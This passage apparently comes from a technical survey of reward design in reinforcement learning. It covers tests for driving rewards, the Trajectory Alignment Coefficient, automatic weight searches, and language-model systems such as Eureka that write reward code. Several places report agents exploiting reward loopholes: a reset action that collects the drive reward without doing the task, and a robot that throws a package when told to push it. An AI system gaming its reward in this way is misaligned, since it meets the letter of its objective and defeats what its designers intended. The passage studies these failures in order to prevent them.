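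Knox and colleagues converted each of the nine rewards to kilometres per crash and compared them with human drivers. None required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the most cautious reward would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, which they say should not be held to road standards.)

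A designer might keep a penalty small because an untrained agent facing a large one may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues argue that the true reward should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest instead starting with a good policy, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

The test shows how heavily a reward penalizes a crash relative to other outcomes, but the designer has to decide how heavy that penalty should be. Human accident rates give only rough bounds on it. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all outcomes in money, as governments already do for some risks. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

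Rewards for other outcomes are harder to set. If the reward is proportional to the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway gets as much reward for progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes, but how much better it is depends on where the first taxi leaves its passengers and what they had planned to do.

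Their other six checks look for the following problems, of which the last three are only warning signs:

- Shaping that may change the best policy. Of the eight rewards with shaping that they examined in detail, none came with an explicit separation of shaping from the true reward or an argument that the shaping was harmless.
- Loopholes. If a trained agent does something undesirable, the designer can compare the return of that run with the return of the same run minus the undesirable part. If the original run scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.
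- Missing outcomes. All ten rewards left out at least one outcome that Knox and colleagues consider necessary, such as passenger experience.
- Outcomes counted twice. For example, a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both charge for damage to the car.
- Design by trial and error.
- An incomplete description of the problem. Only one of the ten publications fully stated its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.

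*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other framework for validating driving rewards. It also described some of these checks as impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and called for automatic ones.

### Scoring a reward before training

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient turns the ranking check into a score that a designer can read after every change of weights, without training an agent. A person first watches pairs of recorded runs and picks the better run in each. The designer then calculates the return of every run under the proposed reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two sets of preferences agree:

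(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is a form of Kendall's tau and runs from −1 to 1. If a reward agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs, disagrees on 2 and ties on 1, the coefficient is 10/√(15 × 14) = 0.69.

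A person's inconsistent preferences limit the score that any reward can reach. If someone prefers run A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of returns can match all three preferences, because if A's return is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's. The best possible reward agrees with the person on two of the three pairs and scores 1/3.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested the coefficient with 11 people, who chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. Access to the coefficient raised their rate of picking rewards that produced good policies by 41 per cent.

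In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners the harder job of setting the weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Its reward has eight terms, including distance to the pad, tilt, engine use, crashes and safe landings. One of the researchers judged 148 pairs of video clips as the domain expert, and each participant saw 15 of these pairs. Each time they changed the weights, all 11 participants saw the new returns for both runs in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

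Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each participant's final reward and measured how often the agents touched down on the pad in 125 test episodes.

| Feedback | Final coefficient | Landings on the pad | Changes of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns only | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Returns only | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Returns only | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Returns only | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Returns only | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
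| Returns and coefficient | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Returns and coefficient | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Returns and coefficient | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Returns and coefficient | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Returns and coefficient | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Returns and coefficient | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

Landing rates averaged 63 per cent with the coefficient and 20 per cent without it. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower on a standard questionnaire, but they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The difference in landing rates is only suggestive because there were so few participants. Muslimani and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

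The individual results also show that a high coefficient doesn't guarantee a useful reward. The coefficient measures how well a reward specifies the task, not whether an agent can learn from it. Rewards with coefficients of 0.62 and 0.64 led to near-perfect landings, while one with 0.68 led to none. The participant who scored 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and 0 for everything else. This reward ranks most runs as the expert did, but the landing rate was 17 per cent, probably because the reward is sparse.

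It also depends on the expert's judgement. When both runs in a pair failed, the expert preferred a quick crash to hovering before an inevitable one, because crashing quickly saved fuel. Another expert might have chosen differently, which would have changed the score for the same weights.

### Learning the weights from the same comparisons

Since tuning remained laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also had a computer adjust the weights to raise the coefficient. The coefficient itself changes in jumps as pairs switch order, which gives an optimiser no direction to follow. They therefore replaced it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which averages

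tanh(α × (return of the preferred run − return of the other run))

over all the pairs, where α sets how sharply the function responds to a difference in returns. With α at 1, a difference of 0.5 in the right direction counts as 0.46 and a difference of 3 as 0.995. The curve is almost flat for large differences in either direction, so a pair that the reward gets badly wrong has little influence on the weights. This helps if the person mislabelled the pair. The standard method, which uses a cross-entropy loss, keeps pushing hard to correct such pairs.

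In Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards that Soft-TAC learned from the 148 comparisons landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for cross-entropy, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Soft-TAC rewards did about as well as those that participants had tuned with the coefficient, and significantly better than those tuned without it. Agents trained on the simulator's own reward, which uses the same eight terms, landed every time, so there were better weights than those the participants or the optimiser found.

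Comparisons may also leave a weight largely undetermined. In the racing simulator *Gran Turismo 7*, Muslimani and colleagues used 1,429 comparisons in which the faster lap was always preferred. They learned only the weight on progress along the track and kept the others fixed. With the default weight of 1, the average lap time was 276.0 seconds. The Soft-TAC loss raised the weight to 7, which reduced the average to 270.7 seconds. With the same comparisons, the cross-entropy loss lowered the weight to 0.5, and the average was 277.7 seconds. The choice of loss function could change the weight by a factor of 14 because the comparisons didn't show how much speed is worth relative to everything else in the reward.

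Comparisons of single runs also cannot show whether a reward function accepts too much risk. Knox's returns of 10, 0 and −50 put a successful drive, a parked car and a crash in the right order, so they would score a perfect 1 on those outcomes. Yet a policy that crashes on one drive in six and succeeds on the rest would have the same expected return as staying parked. The 2025 version of the coefficient also allows comparisons between distributions of runs, which could include a policy that crashes once in 10,000 drives. The person would then have to judge whether that policy is better than staying parked, as the indifference test also requires.

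## Automatic search over reward weights

A computer can tune reward weights by trial and error if it can score a trained agent on the true objective. It proposes a set of weights, trains an agent with them, scores its behavior and uses the scores so far to choose the next set. Unlike the linear programs in earlier sections, this outer loop doesn't need transition probabilities or a list of correct actions. But it uses a lot of computing time, because each set usually requires at least one full training run.

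### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the problem that such a search tries to solve. The optimal reward function is the one whose agent achieves the highest fitness F, averaged over a range of environments. F measures the true objective over the agent's whole lifetime. If θ stands for the reward weights, there are two nested optimisations:

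- **Inner:** the agent learns to maximise its return under the reward R_θ, which produces a history h_θ.
- **Outer:** the designer chooses θ to maximise the expected value of F(h_θ).

Singh and colleagues tried this in an earlier version of Hungry-Thirsty with the same true objective, where the agent lives for 75,000 steps without a restart. They evaluated all 3,240 reward functions in their search space. For each one, they simulated whole lifetimes with food and water in different corners, repeated this for a coarse grid of learning rates and exploration rates, and kept the best average. With 10 environments and 9 pairs of settings, for example, such a search would take 291,600 lifetimes.

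The best reward was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5] for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, respectively. Rewards such as [0, 0, 1, 1], which match the true objective exactly, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the agent, whose value estimates started near zero, needed negative rewards to make it explore. Booth and colleagues' PPO and A2C agents, however, did best with [0, 0, 1, 1], so the optimal reward depends on the learner as well as the task.

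The first two numbers differ by 0.04, which acts as a penalty for thirst. Fitness peaked at this penalty, and only a narrow range around it beat the best reward that ignored thirst. Some other rewards favored not being thirsty so strongly that the agent rarely ate.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Real agents have limited time, memory and foresight, and a reward that differs from the true objective can partly make up for these limits. An agent that always found the optimal policy at once would gain nothing from such a reward, because no policy can score higher on the true objective than the one that maximises it.

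Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested this in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010) with a simulated bird that searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. The true objective is the average number of worms eaten per step. The bird chooses each move by planning a fixed number of steps ahead. The worm is never more than six steps away, so a bird that plans six steps ahead does best with the true objective as its reward. If the bird plans only three steps ahead, a worm five steps away has no effect on its plans, and all its moves look equally good. An extra reward for visiting places it hasn't been recently makes it keep searching the corridors. With such a reward, birds that planned three to five steps ahead eventually ate as many worms as those that planned six.

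A limited agent may also need to learn something before the true objective can reward it. In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, food appeared in boxes only in the second half of the agent's 20,000-step lifetime. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening a box slightly more than doing nothing. An agent using it already knew how to open boxes when the food appeared, while an agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn.

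In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues use the term "weak mitigation" to mean that rewards exist which help make up for an agent's limits. Searching for such a reward may still not be worthwhile, because the same computing time could be used to train the agent for longer.

### The cost of a search

If a reward has five weights and the designer wants to try ten values of each, a full grid has 100,000 combinations. At four hours per run, the time Yang and colleagues reported for a four-legged robot on a laptop, the grid would take about 46 years on one machine. Fixing one weight as the unit for the others leaves 10,000 combinations, or about 4.6 years. A guided search that stops after 300 runs would take 50 days, but it may miss the best combination.

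Random variation between training runs makes the search take longer. If scores range from 0 to 1 and vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.14, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.11, which is too large to reliably detect a true difference of 0.05. Cutting the standard error to 0.025 takes about 63 runs of each reward. Even three runs per candidate would lengthen the guided search from 50 days to 150.

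A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores also tends to pick a candidate whose score was high partly by luck. The designer should therefore retrain the top candidates with new random seeds before trusting their scores.

### Search that treats training as a black box

AutoRL, which Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied to simulated robots, uses only the weights that go into training and the score that comes out. It works as follows:

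1. Start 100 training runs in parallel, each with randomly chosen weights.
2. When a run finishes, test its policy on 50 trajectories and average the scores on the true objective.
3. Fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process to all the weights and scores so far. For any untested weights, the model gives a predicted score and a measure of its uncertainty.
4. Use the model to choose the next weights, favouring those with a high predicted score or high uncertainty, and start a new run.
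5. Stop after up to 1,000 runs and keep the policy with the best score.

This way of choosing weights is usually called Bayesian optimisation, although Faust and colleagues call the method evolutionary. An evolutionary search in the narrower sense draws a batch of candidates, selects the best and draws the next batch near them.

Faust and colleagues tested AutoRL on four tasks: a four-legged robot called Ant, a two-legged walker, a humanoid that has to stand up and a humanoid that has to run. The true objective was height for the standing task and distance for the others. The search adjusted the weights on up to four existing reward terms, for achievement, control effort, impacts and staying alive. For comparison, they ran a similar search over learning settings, such as the learning rate and the discount factor, with the reward unchanged.

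With the SAC training algorithm, tuning the reward worked better than tuning the learning settings on all four tasks. The gain was small on the simpler tasks, but the running humanoid's score improved by 489 per cent. With PPO, reward tuning did better on two of the four. The search needed a lot of simulation, since a PPO run for the humanoid took about 158 million steps and 1,000 such runs take about 158 billion.

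The search also found different weights for different algorithms. With SAC, the running humanoid's weight on speed was 2.7 times its weight on impacts, but with PPO it was only 0.23 times. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because AutoRL trains only one agent on each set of weights. A designer who only wants a finished policy can keep the one from a lucky run, but the same weights may do worse in a second run.

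### Tuning weights and learning settings together

Faust and colleagues kept the learning settings at their default values while they searched for rewards. This saves time, but tuning one and then the other can miss the best combination. Suppose two rewards and two learning rates give these scores:

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 50 | 40 |
| Reward B | 30 | 80 |

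A designer who starts with the low learning rate picks reward A, finds that the high rate makes it worse, and stops at 50. Searching over rewards and learning rates together can reach 80. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are common, because the rankings of rewards under different learning rates hardly agreed.

In 2009, Singh and colleagues searched over rewards and learning settings jointly, using the best learning and exploration rates for each reward. In a grid search, adding two settings with ten values each multiplies the number of combinations by 100. Bayesian and evolutionary searches can treat the settings as extra weights, but they must then explore more dimensions with the same number of runs.

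### Changing the weights during a run

Population-based training avoids starting every candidate from scratch. A population of agents trains in parallel, each with its own reward weights. At intervals, the program scores all of them on the true objective and replaces the worst agents with copies of the best, including their neural networks and weights. It then changes the copied weights slightly and training continues. With 30 agents, the whole search costs about as much as 30 training runs. (The program can't compare agents by their training returns, because an agent with larger weights would have a higher return for the same behaviour.)

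*Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) describes a related 2019 method by Jaderberg and colleagues, who built extra rewards from a game's points and used evolution to set the rewards' parameters.

The best reward can change as the agent improves. Devidze illustrates this with a learner that starts by choosing actions at random. The designed reward first penalises only the worst action and rewards the rest equally. Once the learner has dropped that action, the updated reward penalises the second worst as well, and so on. Population-based training has to find such changes from the agents' scores alone.

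Population-based training favours weights that raise an agent's score early. A reward that encourages exploration may lower the score at first, and the program may replace that agent before exploration improves it. The final weights may also fail when used alone to train a new agent, because the successful agent trained on a sequence of weights. Lagrangian methods and learned penalties also adjust a penalty or its weight during training, but they calculate the change from the agent's costs or value estimates without comparing agents.

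### Gradients through the agent's learning

A gradient method calculates how a small change in the reward function would change the agent's behaviour, and how that would change performance on the true objective. Sorg and colleagues did this for agents that plan by scoring each action a few steps ahead and usually taking the one with the highest score. The effect of a reward parameter on these scores can be calculated step by step, just as the scores are. The agent can therefore improve its reward function while it acts, within a single lifetime. Sorg and colleagues proved that the parameters converge under certain conditions, typically to a local optimum, so a very different reward function might be better.

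Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn a policy. A neural network with parameters θ produces an extra reward for each action, and the score in the task serves as the true objective. If φ stands for the policy's parameters, each round has five steps:

1. The agent acts for a while with its current policy and records what happens.
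2. It updates φ to φ′, using the task reward plus λ times the extra reward.
3. The program estimates how the task return changes with φ′. It reuses the recorded data and corrects for the change in policy.
4. It calculates how φ′ would have differed if θ had been slightly different.
5. It multiplies the two results and adjusts θ in the direction that raises the task return.

Suppose the extra reward has a single weight, and raising that weight by 1 would have increased φ′ by 0.2. If the task return rises by 5 for each unit of φ′, the gradient is 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the program raises the weight. If the task return falls as φ′ rises, the program lowers the weight.

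This method adjusts thousands of reward parameters in one training run, which a grid search could not do. But it accounts for the effect of only one policy update. In the task with the boxes, the true objective would stay at zero for the first 10,000 steps, so the program would have nothing to learn from during that time.

Zheng and colleagues compared their agents with standard A2C agents on 15 Atari games and reported better results on all 15, by more than 10 per cent on nine. However, they tried six values of λ and four of another coefficient and reported the best results, while the standard agents kept their default settings. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra tuning. They did not tune separately for each task on five simulated robots, where the task reward arrived only every 20 steps. The learned rewards improved results on four robots and worsened them on the fifth,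 Ant. Ibrahim and colleagues list the need for careful parameter tuning among the method's drawbacks.

### What the designer still chooses

A search over reward weights can only improve the true objective, which is the score it uses to compare policies. Faust and colleagues trained a humanoid to stand up, but few agents reached the standing height of about 1.4 metres. Many stopped at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned to sit up or rise to one knee. A score based only on whether the humanoid stood would have counted all of these as equal failures, so Faust and colleagues used height instead. The resulting policy rose steadily to just above a kneeling position. When they used the task's standard return as the objective, the humanoid stood up fully but kept falling over and getting up again. The designer has to decide which of these behaviours is better. The standard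 return is itself a weighted sum with weights set by hand, so using it as the objective still relies on some manual tuning.

A search over weights cannot add a missing term. If a driving reward has no term for passenger comfort, the search can affect comfort only through the weights on other terms. Language models can propose new terms by writing reward code, although *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that the later rounds of such searches mainly adjust coefficients.

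An automatic search can miss good weights if the values it tries are too far apart. In Hungry-Thirsty, a search that tried thirst penalties only in steps of 0.1 would have skipped the peak at 0.04. *Bridging the Gap* used weights from 1.5 down to 0.00000025 in size for its walking robots. If a search had tried 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on for the smallest of these, even its lowest non-zero value would have been 400,000 times too large. Spacing the values by powers of ten helps, but the designer still has to choose where the range starts and ends.

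### A searched reward in a new environment

The designer also chooses the environments for the search, and a reward that works well in them may fail elsewhere. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. He registered the main tests publicly before the search began, so he could not have chosen them to suit the results.

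Metoyer's reward has four drives, one each for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and toggling a door or box. Each drive has a need, h, which starts at 0.5. The matching event lowers the need by an amount called the relief, and the need may refill over time. The reward at each step is the fall in

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄².

Each drive has a weight, a relief and a refill rate, so there are 12 numbers to choose. The evolutionary search selected a reward in which picking something up has a weight of 0.632 and a relief of 0.633. The first pickup therefore lowers the need from 0.5 to 0 and earns 0.632 × 0.25 = 0.158. This need never refills, so later pickups earn nothing. Dropping and toggling work the same way.

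One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the best ones. The other drew candidates at random. Each search tried 120 candidates, with three PPO runs per candidate on each of two training tasks. PPO's settings stayed fixed. Including the retraining of finalists, the searches took 1,560 runs of about two million steps each and cost about $22 in computing.

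Each candidate's score was its average success rate over all of training. During the search, the best candidate from CMA-ES scored 0.707 and the best from random search scored 0.610. Metoyer then retrained the top three candidates from each search with ten new seeds per task. The scores of all three CMA-ES candidates fell, to between 0.497 and 0.596, while those of all three random-search candidates rose, to between 0.619 and 0.632. Lucky first scores could explain the falls but not the rises, which may come from the change of seeds.

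He chose one reward from each search and trained 20 new agents with it on each training task and on KeyCorridor, which the searches had not used. The table gives their average scores and those for three other ways of training agents.

| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey (training) | UnlockPickup (training) | KeyCorridor (new) | Runs that solved KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
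| Bonus for new views | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

Both searched rewards helped on the new task, and the one from CMA-ES helped more. On the training tasks, the registered tests did not show that the CMA-ES reward was better than the one from random search. Random search may have done comparably well because only a few choices mattered. If a good reward needed only positive weights on pickups and toggles and no refill for either, one random candidate in 16 would meet all four requirements, or about seven in 120.

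The hand-designed reward did best on KeyCorridor, but there it counted only picking up keys and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where it used general events, it did much worse than the searched rewards. The searched reward may have done worse on KeyCorridor because it rewards opening the first door of any kind, so it gives the agent no further reason to open the locked one. Metoyer did not test this explanation. The evidence for transfer comes from a single new task.

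He also retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward after adding an action that set all four needs to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode earns all of V (0.64), the most reward the drives can give in any episode. The agent then has nothing to gain from the drives by picking up a key or opening a door. The average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and only 4 of 20 runs solved the task, compared with all 20 without the reset. Agents with no extra reward had scored 0.286.

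The reset did not exist during the search, so nothing in the search favored rewards that could withstand it. Metoyer recommends that the search environments include any exploits the designer can foresee, and that the tasks differ more in structure than his two training tasks, which both needed a key and a door.

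## Language models that write reward functions

A large language model, a neural network trained on text and code, can write new reward terms, which a search over weights cannot do. Since 2023, researchers have used such models in place of a person to analyze a trained agent and revise its reward.

### From task description to revised reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used the language model GPT-4 in a loop:

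1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. The program trains an agent on each function that runs without errors.
3. It scores each agent on the true objective, which here was the benchmark's own measure of success, and keeps the reward whose agent scored highest.
4. It records the value of each term in that reward at several points during training.
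5. GPT-4 receives the reward, its score and this record, and writes 16 revised versions.

One search had five rounds, or 80 trainings. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, which makes 400.

The record of terms helps because a low score alone isn't enough to identify what went wrong. Suppose a reward for pressing a button has one term for reaching the button and another for pushing it down. If the first term rises during training and the second stays at zero, the agent gets to the button but never pushes it. The second term may then need a larger weight or a different formula.

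Ma and colleagues print an example for a robot hand that has to turn an object. The first draft of the reward function added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand got more reward for moving away. The revision replaced this with exp(−10 × distance), which is highest at contact. It also raised a constant in another term from 20 to 30 and added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5. As printed, the penalty is 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. The loop doesn't check for such errors, because it keeps a reward function if the agent trained on it scores well.

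*Text2Reward* (2023) introduced a similar method at about the same time. It gives the model a compact description of the environment instead of the source code, and a person can watch videos of the trained agent and comment in ordinary language. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, its rewards matched or beat expert-written ones in success rate and learning speed.

### One round with a button

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* follows one round of Eureka on a task from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems. In this task, the arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed the checks for coding errors. Eureka then used PPO to train one agent on each function for a million steps.

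Rewards written by the same model from the same task description produced agents with success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent. The program kept the best reward and reported how its terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training, and the model used this report to write a revision. Eureka takes only the best reward into the next round, so a reward with one good idea and a bad weight is discarded.

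### Eureka's results

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. Its rewards matched or beat the task designers' own on 24 of the 29, and the average improvement was 52 per cent. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen through a series of increasingly hard training stages.

The training algorithm's settings favoured the human rewards, because researchers had tuned them to work well with those rewards. But Eureka had up to 400 training runs per task to raise its score, while the human rewards stayed fixed. The results show that Eureka's loop can replace an expert's revisions when a simulator is fast and already contains a measure of success.

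### Choosing what to revise

Later systems try to waste fewer trainings. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange the rewards in a tree, with each revision attached to the reward it came from. To decide where to continue, the program starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

Q + λ × (√(2 ln(N + 1)/n) + v).

Q reflects the best scores found on that branch, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N is the number of visits to the parent, n is the number of visits to the branch, and v is the language model's rating of the reward. Suppose the parent has had 10 visits, one branch has a Q of 1 after six visits, and another has a Q of 0.5 after one. Leaving out v, their values are 1.45 and 1.60 when λ is 0.5, so the program chooses the less-visited branch. When λ is 0.2, the values are 1.18 and 0.94, so it chooses the higher-scoring branch. RF-Agent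 lowers λ during the search. Once a branch is chosen, the language model can change the structure of its reward, change the reward's weights, borrow terms from high-scoring rewards, reason from the history of the branch, or write a deliberately different reward.

Gao and colleagues compared three methods on seven tasks, using GPT-4o and 80 training runs per search. On a scale where the human reward scores 1 and the plain success measure scores 0, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. More than half of RF-Agent's average comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The human reward scored only 0.11 there and the plain measure 0.04, so RF-Agent's 0.79 counts as almost 11 on this scale. Without that task, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini they are 1.25 and 0.83, so RF-Agent's tree search helped more when the language model was weaker.

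*REvolve* (2024) keeps several populations of reward functions. A language model alters one reward function or combines two from the same population, and the result joins that population only if it scores at least the population's average. The original version was meant for tasks such as driving, where nobody has a formula for good behaviour. People compare videos of two agents, and the program converts their choices into ratings like those used in chess, which serve as the scores. An automatic version uses the benchmark's score instead.

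In these methods, a fixed rule decides which past results the model sees. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, found that in tree searches on seven tasks, 77 per cent of 684 rewards neither improved the best score nor appeared in any later prompt. Their system saves every reward, score, training curve and error message in files. A coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands and edit files, reads what it chooses, keeps notes and writes the next batch of rewards. One fixed rule still tells the agent when to refine the best reward and when to start afresh. The agent cannot change this rule, the scoring program or the recorded scores.

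On ten tasks with a pair of simulated hands, this system reached an average success rate of 91.8 per cent with 128 training runs per search. Five earlier methods reached between 64.0 and 79.2 per cent with the same budget. Agents trained directly on the success signal averaged 1.4 per cent. The benchmark already defined success, so the written rewards only had to guide the agent towards it.

The coding agent's advantage depended on the task and the language model. In traffic-light control, which provides feedback at every step, all the methods performed nearly equally. With a language model that does not reason before answering, the system made almost no progress.

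### Training the model that proposes rewards

The language models in these systems don't change during a search and get information about earlier attempts only from the prompt. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, instead train a small language model to propose better rewards. In their method, DERL, the model writes arithmetic formulas that combine a few ready-made measures and numbers. In a text-based household simulation, g₁ is 1 if the agent completes its task, and g₂, g₃ and g₄ rate its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One proposed reward was g₁ + g₂ × g₃/2 − g₄/3.

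The small model proposes eight formulas at a time, and each one trains a separate agent. The agents' success rates on a set of validation tasks serve as rewards for the small model. In the first batch of one search, the eight rates were 0, 0, 0.850, 0.879, 0.023, 0.885, 0 and 0.895, with an average of 0.44. The update makes formulas like the four successful ones more likely and the others less likely. By the fourth batch the average was 0.87, mainly because the model had stopped writing formulas that crashed or penalised success. It made less progress at ranking the good formulas. It wrote one formula three times in the fourth batch, and the three agents trained on it scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879, a spread almost as large as the differences between the best formulas.

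Cheng and colleagues compared this method with other ways of proposing reward formulas for a set of school mathematics problems, using 56 training runs for each. The final agents answered 79.2 per cent correctly with the trained proposer, 77.2 per cent with GPT-4o as the proposer, and 76.5 per cent with random proposals. Rewarding only correct answers gave 75.8 per cent. The gains are small, but the trained proposer is a much smaller model than GPT-4o. When the researchers reversed the sign of one measure so that it penalised correct formatting, the proposer compensated by learning to give that measure a negative weight.

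### Judging rewards without training, or without a score

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) presents CARD, a system that reduces training by checking each reward first. CARD stores runs from earlier rounds and calculates their returns under the new reward. If the successful runs don't score higher than the failed ones, the language model revises the reward before any agent trains on it. Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, this check doesn't show whether an agent can learn from the reward.

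All of these systems still need a measure of success. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a model that can interpret images. The model splits an instruction into subtasks, such as walking to a package, standing behind it and pushing it gently. It looks at video frames from each trained agent, scores each subtask between 0 and 1 and explains the score. The program keeps the reward with the highest average score, and the model uses the explanations to revise that reward.

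This system, called RDA, can detect failures that a success rate misses. A humanoid robot instructed to push a package delivered it by throwing it when trained on Eureka's reward, which counts as success. With RDA's reward, the robot pushed the package as instructed, yet the two methods had similar success rates. Lee and colleagues measured how well the agents followed instructions by having an image model rate the videos. That model and the one RDA uses are different, but OpenAI developed both. If they tend to overlook the same things, the ratings overstate how well RDA's agents followed instructions.

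The table gives the size of one search in each system's own tests. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists the published settings for REvolve and CARD.

| System | What it revises | How it judges rewards | Trainings per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Best reward of the last round | Benchmark score | 80 |
| RF-Agent | A branch of a tree | Benchmark score and the model's own rating | 80 or 512 |
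| REvolve | Members of several populations | Human preferences or benchmark score | 112 |
| CARD | The latest reward | Check on recorded runs, then feedback from training | Up to 3 |
| RDA | Best reward of the last round | Image model | 20 or 40 |
| Li and colleagues' agent | Whatever it chooses | Benchmark score | 72 or 128 |
| DERL | The proposer itself | Success on validation tasks | 40 to 128 |

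The published gains can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different language models, tasks and budgets. Results conflict even for the same pair of methods. Gao and colleagues found that RF-Agent clearly beat Eureka on tasks with two simulated hands. When Li and colleagues ran both on the same benchmark with a different language model and a quarter as many training runs, Eureka scored 79.2 per cent and RF-Agent 70.7.

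### A comparison on equal terms

Researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh set out to settle such disagreements in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. They built the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), which expresses each of 14 published methods as a list of settings for one shared program. They compared six of these methods (Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R*, CARD and RDA) on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with five or ten searches per method on each task. The same language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 agents, except CARD's, which trained four.

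REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did better on the fourth, which used a humanoid robot. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD had a tenth of the training and did worse than the rest, but by less than one might expect.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

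- judging each agent at the point in training when its own reward was highest, instead of at the end;
- giving the model a summary of the results;
- using success at the task as the score;
- showing the model the last four turns of the search.

The other 26, including advice on how to write rewards, the environment's source code and REvolve's separate populations, had no clear benefit. With 30 comparisons and 95 per cent confidence intervals, chance alone would produce about one apparent gain, so one of the four gains may be a fluke.

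To find a better combination, the researchers started from RDA and tried 24 variations on four Meta-World tasks. The last one, ERA-U, raised the average success rate on those tasks by 21 percentage points. It adds five features to RDA, such as having the model describe its idea before writing the code and giving the image model numerical data from the simulator as well as pictures. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks rewards by the benchmark's own measure. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and the order held when the researchers left out every task they had used during development. Every method solved one task, and an older method had the highest average on 7 of the other 20.

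### What the later rounds add

Improvements got smaller over the five rounds, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients. The language model then works much like a numerical search.

They also used EPIC distance, which ignores scale and potential-based shaping, to measure how far each round's best reward was from the one supplied with the task. The distance is 0 for rewards that always favour the same policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, it was about 0.2 for rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD and 0.65 for random rewards, so even the first drafts captured most of the task. Further rounds didn't bring the rewards closer, as the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 pairs of method and task and rose in ten. A smaller distance didn't predict a higher score, which fits the earlier finding that the best reward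 for a limited learner need not resemble the true objective.

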